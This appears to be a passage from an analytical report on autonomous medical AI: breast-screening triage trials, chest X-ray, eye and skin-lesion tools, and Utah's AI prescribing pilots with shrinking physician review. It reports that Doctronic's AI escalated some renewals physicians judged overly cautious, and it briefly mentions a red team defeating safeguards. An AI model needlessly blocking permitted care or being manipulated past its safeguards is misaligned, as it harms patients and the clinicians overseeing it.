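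AI helps radiologists find more cancers in the scans they read, so total detection can rise even when most scans go unread. This overall gain can hide cancers missed in the scans that AI clears, and the women who have those cancers don't benefit from the extra detections in other women.

No woman in AITIC depended on AI alone. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, from ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara, explains that the researchers evaluated each examination under both standard double reading and the AI strategy. This was the right way to begin, and it allowed a fair comparison on the same women. But it means the trial measured the decisions the AI strategy would have produced.

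Other studies have applied the idea to old scans:

- In Norway, Moshina and colleagues tested a commercial AI on 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could have cut human reading by about 70%, while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.
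- In a Danish simulation that RSNA describes, AI cleared low-risk women and recalled high-risk ones by itself, and people read only the scans in between. Workload fell by 49.7%, and detection rose slightly. When AI simply replaced the second radiologist, workload fell by almost as much, but sensitivity dropped by 1.5%.

The table separates what AI decided in each study from what people read.

| Study | What AI decided | Who read the scans | Change in reading |
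|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Whether one or two radiologists read the scan | One or two radiologists read every scan | 44% less |
| PRAIM | Which scans to tag as normal and which to query | Radiologists read every scan | Not measured directly |
| PRAIM, automation scenario | Which scans to clear | Radiologists read every scan, and the calculation left out some readings | 57% less |
| AITIC | Which scans to clear | Standard double reading also covered every scan | 64% less |
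| Norwegian study | Which scans to clear | Radiologists had already read every scan | About 70% less |
| Danish simulation | Which women to clear and which to recall | Radiologists had already read every scan | 50% less |

The claim that programmes can safely leave more than half of mammograms unread rests on calculations from scans that people did read. These calculations deserve some weight, because when radiologists read the same scans as the AI, researchers can directly count the cancers that would be lost if AI-cleared scans went unread. In PRAIM the loss would have been small, at 20 cancers, or about 1% of those found in the AI group.

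The calculations can't show how a programme would perform after the parallel reading stopped. If an X-ray machine began to produce slightly different images and the AI started marking more cancers as normal, radiologists would no longer be reading those scans and able to notice. The first sign might be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the AITIC researchers want automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before anyone adopts their approach.

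Comparing rates of rare errors also requires very large studies. In PRAIM, radiologists found a cancer in about one in 5,800 of the scans that the AI rated normal. At that rate, the roughly 21,900 scans that AI cleared in AITIC would contain about four cancers. A system that missed twice as many would miss about eight, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

The next big trial, EDITH in the UK, won't settle whether scans can be released without individual review, because at least one person will read every image. It is planned to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to its trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). One group will have standard double reading. In another, AI will look for cancers after a person has read the scan. In the third, AI will send low-risk scans to one reader and high-risk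 scans to two. At least two people will make the final decisions about cancer. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which can issue a final report on a chest X-ray without a radiologist, but only when it finds no abnormality. All other X-rays go to a radiologist.

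In a 2023 study, Plesner and colleagues tested the system on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It recognised 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports. The radiologists' figure is probably lower partly because a report written for a colleague may leave out minor or long-standing findings. For critical abnormalities, the system recognised 99.8%, compared with 93.5% for the reports.

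Because of this caution, ChestLink could have reported only 28% of the normal X-rays. That was 7.8% of the total, since most of the patients had something abnormal on their X-ray. A clinic that screens mostly healthy people could expect to automate a larger share.

This study looked back at X-rays that radiologists had already reported, so it too only estimates what autonomous reporting would do. A later study by Plesner and colleagues, of a different product, gives a reason to consider how serious errors are as well as how many there are. At suitable settings, the AI missed no more critical findings than the radiologists' reports did, but its mistakes were more serious on average. Radiologists may be more likely to overlook something faint and unimportant, while software can occasionally miss something that most doctors would see.

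### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness if untreated. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR to look for it without a specialist interpreting the images. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either reports more than mild retinopathy and recommends seeing an eye specialist, or recommends another test in 12 months. It gives no result if the photographs aren't good enough.

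A specialist sees patients who test positive, but no one has to look at the retinal photographs of those who test negative. In the trial that supported the software's authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with an independent reading centre's assessment. The software identified 87.2% of the people with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

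It therefore missed about one in eight people with the disease, a much higher share than ChestLink missed. Yearly testing makes this more tolerable, because retinopathy usually worsens slowly and the next test may find it in time. If the misses were random, fewer than 2% of cases would go undetected in two tests a year apart. They probably aren't entirely random, since an eye that is hard for the software to assess one year may be just as hard the next. The comparison with current care also matters, because many people with diabetes don't get their eyes checked every year.

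### Skin lesions in the NHS

The NHS has moved towards releasing negative results without individual review in skin cancer, where a wrong result can be more urgent. General practitioners in England referred more than 650,000 people with suspected skin cancer in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them waited longer than the 28-day standard for an answer, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM, an AI tool made by Skin Analytics, analyses the image. If DERM labels the lesion as cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. If it labels the lesion benign, the service can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with advice to seek help if the lesion changes.

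DERM is authorised to work with or without a professional's "second read". The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS in England, recommends it for three years on condition that its maker, Skin Analytics, and hospitals collect more evidence. NHS England suggests that a hospital start with the second read and move to autonomous use once it is confident in how the system works locally. It doesn't specify a number of cases or a maximum error rate for that move. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* presents this guidance as a recommendation to move to autonomous use. That reading is in the company's interest, but the guidance's wording supports it.

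Patients with black or brown skin continue to get the second read for the full three years. DERM's results for them have so far been similar to those for other patients, but skin cancer is rarer in these groups and they make up few of the cases. This is a good example of using human review where evidence is limited, even if the system has not performed badly. NICE's *Recommendations* also include regular monitoring of accuracy and a national framework for local oversight.

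In the company's data from NHS services between April 2020 and November 2023, DERM working alone flagged 97% of skin cancers and 95% of melanomas, the most dangerous common type. NICE's *Committee discussion* notes that the data covered 85,955 lesions, but that only 27,747 of these were assessed in hospital services with a recent version of DERM and had final outcomes. Outcomes are hard to collect for patients whom DERM discharges because they usually have no biopsy. A missed cancer is discovered only if the patient returns and someone links it to the earlier discharge.

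*NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024) covers a report on more than 33,500 NHS patients. Of the lesions DERM classified as benign, 99.8% were benign, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. NHS England expects DERM to discharge about 30% of cases. If that held for all 650,000 referrals, about 195,000 people a year would leave the urgent pathway based on the software's decision. About 390 of them would have cancer, compared with over 2,000 at the dermatologists' error rate.

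That comparison may unfairly favour DERM. Its patients may have had less cancer, and discharging only the clearest 30% of cases is easier than deciding about everyone, as a dermatologist must. Even so, 390 delayed diagnoses have to be weighed against the 120,000 people who waited too long, some of whom also had cancer.

### From scans to clinical conversations

Each of these systems makes a narrow decision, such as whether a mammogram goes to one reader or two, or whether a mole is benign or needs a dermatologist. A biopsy, a specialist's examination or a few years of follow-up can later show whether the decision was right. The input is also fairly uniform, because trained staff take the same kind of blood sample or photograph each time.

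Even input as uniform as mammograms varies between hospitals. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past NHS mammograms. When researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the data differed enough that they had to reset its threshold. If the system had been clearing scans without human review, the old threshold would have released a different share of cases than expected from the earlier tests.

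A conversation with a patient has none of these advantages to the same degree. Patients choose what to mention, and they describe the same symptom in different words. The AI's reply can be wrong in many ways, such as failing to ask a necessary question, and no single score measures them all. Often no later test shows what the right reply would have been. *Augmentation or erosion?* distinguishes AI that detects abnormalities in images from AI that reasons about a patient's whole case, and finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. Success in these image-based tasks is weak evidence that a chatbot can safely manage a patient's illness without review.

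Prescription renewal falls somewhere between the two. It resembles reading a scan because the software chooses among a few answers, such as renewing, refusing or sending the request to a doctor. But the right answer may depend on information the software doesn't have, such as the lisinopril patient's potassium result. The harm from a wrong renewal may also look like the patient's underlying disease, so nobody traces it to the renewal.

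The later safeguards also differ. A doctor still reads an automatically released potassium result, and a person with diabetes has another eye test in a year. After a wrong prescription renewal, the pharmacist may be the only person left who could stop the patient from taking the drug.

The methods apply to conversational AI better than the results do. Developers could choose one decision from a conversation, such as whether a patient with chest pain needs an ambulance, and compare the AI's answers with the patients' eventual diagnoses. They could have clinicians review every case during the test, as AITIC did, and continue full review for patients on whom there is little data, as the NHS does with DERM.

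Parallel review of conversations would take much more time, however. Radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan that AI had tagged normal, so reading 30,000 such scans would take about 325 hours. If a clinician needed 15 minutes to question each patient independently, 30,000 conversations would take 7,500 hours. A clinician who only read the transcripts could work faster, but would not get answers to questions the AI had failed to ask.

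## Utah's trials of AI prescribing with shrinking physician review

Utah is testing whether doctors can gradually stop approving an AI system's prescriptions. Doctronic's three-phase pilot is the most direct real-world test of whether a person must review every AI decision, but as of December 2026 there was no public sign that it had left the first phase. Its results so far come from a period when a doctor had to approve every renewal.

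### How Utah waives its rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of AI Policy in 2024 and allowed it to temporarily relax state rules for individual companies. The agency that enforces the rule has to agree. In medicine, this is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pilot lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by up to 12 months each time, or end it at any time.

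The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025. The licensing division agreed not to take action against the company for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises renewals under the agreement.

Each prescription still carries a physician's name, and the office presents this as proof that an accountable practitioner is responsible for it. But the division also agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. This reduces the risk to the doctor's licence, but a harmed patient can still sue because the agreement does not affect civil claims.

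### From request to pharmacy

The agreement lists 192 drugs and drug combinations, including lisinopril, vitamin D and blood thinners. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a drug or change a dose. The list leaves out controlled substances and, as a precaution, injectable drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the list also leaves out pain management drugs, but it includes ibuprofen, celecoxib and lidocaine patches, so the exclusion can't cover all pain drugs.

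The lisinopril patient would pay $4 and go through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks Surescripts, an American network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a provider licensed in Utah takes over.
3. The chatbot asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
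4. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It escalates the request to a physician if the case is complex, the information conflicts or the drug may be causing harm.
5. Otherwise it recommends renewal. The patient or the pharmacist can still ask for a physician.

None of these steps retrieves the high potassium result from the hospital. The chatbot asks about tests, but the patient may not know the result or realise that it matters. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists better use of electronic health records among later improvements to the pilot. That could let the system find the result if it receives the hospital's records.

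### What the three phases require

The original agreement set out the phases as follows:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as review of a 10% sample, but under the agreement sampling begins only in phase three. The Utah Department of Commerce told the licensing board that in phase two, clinicians would review prescriptions soon after they were issued. Neither document gives a deadline in hours or days. If the review comes a week later, a patient prescribed lisinopril may already have taken a week's tablets.

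The state has since lengthened phase one. Each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups are the nine classes on the agreement's drug list, the whole list will reach phase two only after physicians have approved at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

Even so, 250 prescriptions include few for each drug in a large class. The cardiovascular class contains about 40 drugs, for an average of roughly six prescriptions each. Common drugs will get more, and the class could advance before physicians have seen a single renewal of some others.

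The agreement also sets no minimum score for any of the benchmarks it names for phase one, such as how often physicians agree with the AI. The office therefore has to decide what is good enough after it has seen the results.

### The first five months

The state published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. They come from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report the percentages, which work out roughly like this for every 100 requests:

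- The AI recommended renewal in 72. The first physician agreed in 66 of these (91%) and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other six.
- A second physician looked at those six and thought four of the renewals were appropriate. One physician or the other had then supported 70 of the 72 (97%).
- The AI escalated the remaining 28 to a physician. Physicians agreed with 19 of these escalations (69%) and thought nine were overly cautious (31%).

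The 91% is a fairer measure of agreement than the 97%. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If the second physician had also checked the approved cases and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have supported only about 83% of the AI's recommendations.

The state told the licensing board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a sensible comparison, because doctors often differ over borderline cases. But the reviewers judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss the same problems the AI did.

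Neither news report gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the AI recommended 100 renewals, the 91% would be compatible with a true agreement rate from 84% to 95%. With 250 renewals, the range would be 87% to 94%. The state has started an independent review of the data but does not appear to have published the findings.

Evidence from before the launch came from a different task, urgent-care consultations. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 of them, co-written by the company's two founders. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. One founder, Adam Oskowitz, has called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's. Neither set of results can support that claim, since both mainly measure how often the AI agrees with doctors.

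The results also leave it unclear how much time the system will save. At the pilot's rates, if 10,000 patients asked for renewals in phase three, physicians would handle 2,800 escalated requests and review a sample of up to 720 of the others. Assuming doctors would otherwise spend 1 minute 55 seconds on each of the 10,000 requests, as in the Portuguese study, the system would save them time only if escalated requests took less than about six minutes on average. Requests that need new laboratory tests could easily take longer.

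Fewer escalations to physicians would help, and Oskowitz says the company can tune the system to approve more cases itself. The state's office welcomes the caution for now and says it isn't rushing to reduce it. With a looser setting, the system would approve some cases that physicians now review, so the 91% figure would no longer apply to the system in use.

### The state's replies to its critics

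Eleven of the licensing board's 14 members signed the April letter calling for the pilot's suspension. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was approving every renewal in phase one. That review addressed the immediate risk to patients but not the board's objection to letting the AI renew prescriptions by itself later. The state also suggested that the members had sidestepped its open-meetings law by writing outside a public meeting, but invited them to examine the pilot's data and assess future proposals. The board and the office later formed a joint working group.

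About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its AI and physicians disagreed and rated the risk in each as minor to moderate at most. Such reports can miss harm because Doctronic only has to report the bad outcomes it learns about.

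The same update mentions a report by an outside "red team", testers who try to make a system misbehave. The team found potential vulnerabilities when a user tried to defeat the safeguards. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits stopped the AI from dispensing controlled substances. These conclusions are more reassuring about honest patients than about people who lie to get a drug, and many drugs that aren't controlled can also be dangerous.

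The state has removed flecainide from Doctronic's list, as the office had proposed. It has also removed butalbital, a sedative that is used in some headache tablets and can cause dependence. The office had said the AI would not handle addictive substances, so butalbital probably should not have been on the list.

Outside researchers have criticised the pilot's design too. Michelle Mello, who is now on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, is concerned about "scope creep", or expansion with little scrutiny. That concern may soon be tested, because Doctronic already hopes to add diabetes medicines and GLP-1 drugs, which include injections for diabetes and weight loss. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a licensing framework with common standards for when clinical AI is ready to practise. One of the four possible long-term models in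 the state's slides is similar, with a supervised "digital residency" before an AI system practises more freely.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system start treatment. Nolla Health's app diagnoses mild to moderate acne and can prescribe eight topical medicines. Users photograph their face and answer health questions, and the AI scores the acne and chooses a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit.

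Physician review shrinks faster in Nolla's pilot than in Doctronic's. For the first 100 patients, two independent Utah physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 400, a physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Before leaving the first stage, Nolla must show at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, with no missed "hard stops", which are rules that block a prescription, for example if the patient is pregnant or under 18.

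Nolla has a clearer standard to meet than Doctronic, but whether it passes may depend on how the state counts agreement. Doctronic would fail a 95% test if only the first physician's judgement counted, but would pass if either physician's approval were enough.

The lower risk justifies a faster schedule. The most likely side effects of these acne treatments are redness, dryness and peeling, so a mistake that a doctor finds a week later will usually do little damage. The licensing board also had more influence this time. Nolla met with the board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

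KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla is exploring an expansion into birth control and that its chief medical adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13. Hormonal contraceptives can, in rare cases, cause blood clots, so a good record with acne creams would be weak evidence that the AI could prescribe contraceptives safely.

Utah approved two other pilots at the same time. August AI will renew prescriptions for adults with stable long-term conditions, after checking for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Expect Fitness will use AI to assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. At first, clinicians review both systems' output before it takes effect, and neither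 company can reduce that review without regulators' written approval. Legion Health has a separate prescription refill pilot.

| Pilot | Condition for reducing review | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in a medicine group, plus state approval | Phase one when the five-month results appeared |
| Nolla | 100 patients, 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Began on 5 October 2026 with approval in advance |
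| August AI | Written approval from regulators | Announced on 5 October 2026, to begin with approval in advance |
| Expect Fitness | Written approval from regulators | Announced on 5 October 2026, to begin with approval in advance |

Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026. The office's FAQ also covers the pilots announced that month. It describes any continuation as the office's decision and does not mention an extension or a move to phase two. In early November, HealthDay still described the cuts to Nolla's review as a future step.

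### What the thresholds can show

Suppose physicians follow 250 renewals and find no serious harm. The true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases in 250:

(1 − 0.012)^250 ≈ 0.05

A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of cases. It gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with having seen no harm:

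| Renewals without serious harm | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | about 1 in 80 |
| 1,250 | about 1 in 420 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

For a system that renews 100,000 prescriptions a year, a rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 seriously harmed patients. The true rate may well be far lower, but 250 renewals are too few to show that. The calculation also assumes that the company hears about every serious harm. If it hears about only half, the highest rate compatible with the results doubles to about 2.4%.

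The state now counts each group of medicines separately, which helps because 250 safe renewals of vitamins and antacids no longer count towards reducing physician review of blood thinners. But each group still has the same 1.2% limit.

Nolla's 95% threshold has a similar weakness. If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of the first 100 cases, the true agreement rate is probably between 89% and 98%. Agreement in 475 of 500 cases would narrow that range to between 93% and 97%. A system with a true rate of 93% would have about a 29% chance of passing the 100-case test, and one with a true rate of exactly 95% would have about a 38% chance of failing it.

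The test of the hard stops may be weaker still, because only patients whom the system should block can reveal a failure. If there are ten such patients among the first 100 and the AI blocks them all, it could still miss up to about a quarter of such patients in future. Nolla could test the hard stops much more thoroughly with invented patients, such as several hundred who mention a pregnancy in different ways. The state says independent auditors will stress-test the safeguards, which could serve the same purpose.

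In the final phase, if a fault affects one prescription in 1,000, a monthly check of 100 prescriptions has only about a 10% chance of including a faulty one. Over a year that chance rises to 70%, but if reviewers recognise only half of the errors they see, their chance of finding the fault is about 45%. If the 100 are a tenth of each month's prescriptions, about 12 patients will have received a faulty one by the end of the year.

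A larger service would find the same fault sooner, but more patients would be affected. If it issued 50,000 prescriptions a month, about 50 patients would receive a faulty one in the first month, and a 10% sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. A small pilot could find faults sooner by checking a larger share of its prescriptions, especially for its riskiest drugs.

Under Utah's rules for Nolla and Expect Fitness, the companies must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. This is a valuable safeguard against serious harm that somebody notices, but it does little about harm that nobody connects with the AI.

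### Measuring what happens to patients

Concordance can't fill that gap, because a physician can agree with a renewal that goes on to harm the patient. It can also make a renewal that would have been safe look like a mistake, because the case counts as a disagreement if the physician asks for a blood test, even if the result is normal.

To measure outcomes, Utah would have to follow patients for several months and record hospital admissions, relevant blood results and days without medicine. It would also need a comparison group of patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way, because some patients on these drugs will fall ill regardless of who renews their prescriptions. The office said in its three-month update that it had no robust evidence of benefit and had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

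Proving safety this way would take a very large study. Suppose serious harm affects one in 1,000 patients who renew prescriptions through a doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group. The first two phases of Doctronic's original plan had 1,250.

The benefit that Doctronic promises would be much easier to test. The company argues that simpler renewals will stop patients from running out of medicine. If 30% of patients normally run out and the AI cuts this to 25%, a trial with about 1,250 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nolla's results would be even easier to measure, since acne is visible and its patients already check in every week. Dermatologists could compare photographs from before and after treatment without knowing whether the AI or a doctor had prescribed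 it.

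## Do people who see only the hard cases stay able to judge them?

In the last phase of Utah's plan, doctors will review only the renewals that the AI escalates and a small sample of the rest. They will need to judge difficult cases well, but they will do much less of the ordinary work that taught them to recognise them. Critics of review by exception object that this loss of practice could weaken reviewers' ability to judge the cases they are given.

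### Bainbridge's operator

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She pointed out that engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the others to the operator, who mostly watches and takes over when something goes wrong. But physical skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. An expert who has only monitored a plant for years may be a beginner again, and has to step in when the plant is behaving strangely and the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge added that automated plants depended on skills their operators had gained by running them manually, and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

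A reviewer of AI decisions is usually busier than Bainbridge's operator. In the earlier example of 10,000 renewal requests, the system flags 670 for a person to review. Bainbridge accepted that operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of experience from their normal work. But the reviewer gets experience only with requests that the software flags as doubtful. The reviewer also gets less practice as the software improves and flags fewer cases. For this reason, Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

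### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the AI was on or off.

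The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The true fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, no higher than before the AI was introduced.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have inspected the bowel more quickly, but the study had no data on how long they took. The patients were also slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained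 after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But they were so rare that the results are compatible with a rise or fall of nearly half. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it. That seems more likely than experts with an average of 27.6 years' experience forgetting within three months how to recognise an adenoma.

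### Later studies of doctors without their AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. It counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) had three radiologists reread 980 chest CT scans they had first reported before using AI.

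| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, polyps, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, polyps, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Chest CT, lung nodules | 37.8% | Not reported | 26.5%, then 43.2% after three months without AI |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after it stopped using the AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss may be temporary. The CT study fits that explanation, because the radiologists reported fewer nodules when they first stopped using AI and more after three months without it. But the study had no independent standard for which nodules were real, and the radiologists may have benefited from seeing the same scans again.

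The Norwegian result is less reassuring about experienced doctors than it looks. AI did not help them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The figures are also compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection without AI did not decline over three years, but doctors may improve with experience over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers accept that the studies differ too much for definitive conclusions.

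None of these studies tested review by exception. The endoscopists still examined every patient themselves, but a reviewer who sees only flagged cases gets no practice with the rest and could lose more skill. A 2018 study of accountants, described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, may be a closer comparison. Software had done part of the accountants' work for over a decade, and when they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

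### What trainees would miss

A trainee has no old skill to fall back on. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term **never-skilling** for failing to develop an ability because AI does the thinking that would have built it. *Deskilling dilemma* argues that trainees who see too few common cases don't learn to recognise patterns fluently.

The renewal example shows how a queue of exceptions could mislead a trainee. About 27% of the flagged requests are unsafe, compared with 2% of all requests. The queue does contain 490 safe requests, but the software wrongly flagged all of them as possibly unsafe. A trainee who learned only from the queue would never see the 9,310 safe requests that look safe, and might block too many ordinary renewals as a result.

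The experimental evidence is indirect. Scientific American reports a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one. The AI group did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code, which is close to what a reviewer has to do. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes similar short-term losses in mathematics and reading, but says these don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

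AI can also help people learn. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), one group that trained with AI detected 68% to 72% of cleft lips and palates across four examinations, compared with 55% to 63% for a group taught conventionally. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while using AI, without a significant loss afterwards. In both studies, learners used AI on a mixture of normal and abnormal cases. These results support teaching with AI, but they do not show that trainees could learn from the exceptions alone.

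### A day of flagged cases

A doctor working at the Portuguese pace could check about 250 ordinary renewals in eight hours, five of them unsafe. A pharmacist who spent PINCER's 20 minutes on each flagged request would check 24 in the same time, about six of them unsafe. Both would see a similar number of unsafe requests, but the pharmacist would have to think hard about nearly every case.

Reviewing only hard cases could be exhausting. Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. But difficulty alone may not cause the strain. In a preliminary study of industrial operators that Bainbridge cites, low stress was associated with complex processes, coherent information and good control over the process. Reviewers might therefore cope well with hard cases if they had the full record and authority to act, and much worse if they had to search several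 databases for a potassium result. None of the studies above measured whether reviewers catch fewer errors as a day of flagged cases goes on.

A queue with many real problems should also keep reviewers more alert, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. The evidence on alertness therefore favours review by exception, but only for the cases in the queue. Reviewers also need to hear what happened to their patients because, as Bainbridge notes, this kind of knowledge grows through use and feedback.

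### Ways to keep reviewers in practice

A service could mix routine cases into the queue, for example by adding one randomly chosen unflagged request for each of the 670 flagged ones. At the Portuguese pace of 1 minute 55 seconds each, the extra requests would add about 21 hours, or roughly 10%, to the 223 hours for the flagged cases. But if reviewers can't tell which requests are routine and spend 20 minutes on every one, the total doubles to about 447 hours. That is more than the roughly 320 hours it would take to check all 10,000 requests at the Portuguese pace.

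The mixed queue would also serve as a random check of the requests the system releases, although on average it would include only one or two of the 20 unsafe ones. It would cut the share of unsafe requests in the queue from 27% to about 14%, losing some of the gain in alertness. A service might therefore do better to review routine cases in a separate session, so that reviewers know to work at a normal pace.

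Another remedy is regular work without AI. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommends scheduled practice with the AI off and separate hospital audits of doctors' performance with and without AI. The evidence from the colonoscopy studies is mixed. The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell after AI was introduced, even though they still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it. The Japanese doctors also divided their time between rooms with and without AI, but their unaided rate did not fall. If the Polish fall was real, working without AI some of the time may not be enough on its own.

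Working without AI for four hours a month would take 2.5% of a full-time reviewer's time. A reviewer of prescription renewals would see about 125 requests in those hours, but only two or three would be unsafe, too few to give much practice or to measure how often the reviewer catches them. Simulation can supply more unsafe cases. A hospital could collect old cases with known outcomes, include many dangerous ones, and tell reviewers immediately what they had missed. Bainbridge thought that a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Archived records might be adequate for renewals, then, but colonoscopy would need expensive equipment or real patients.

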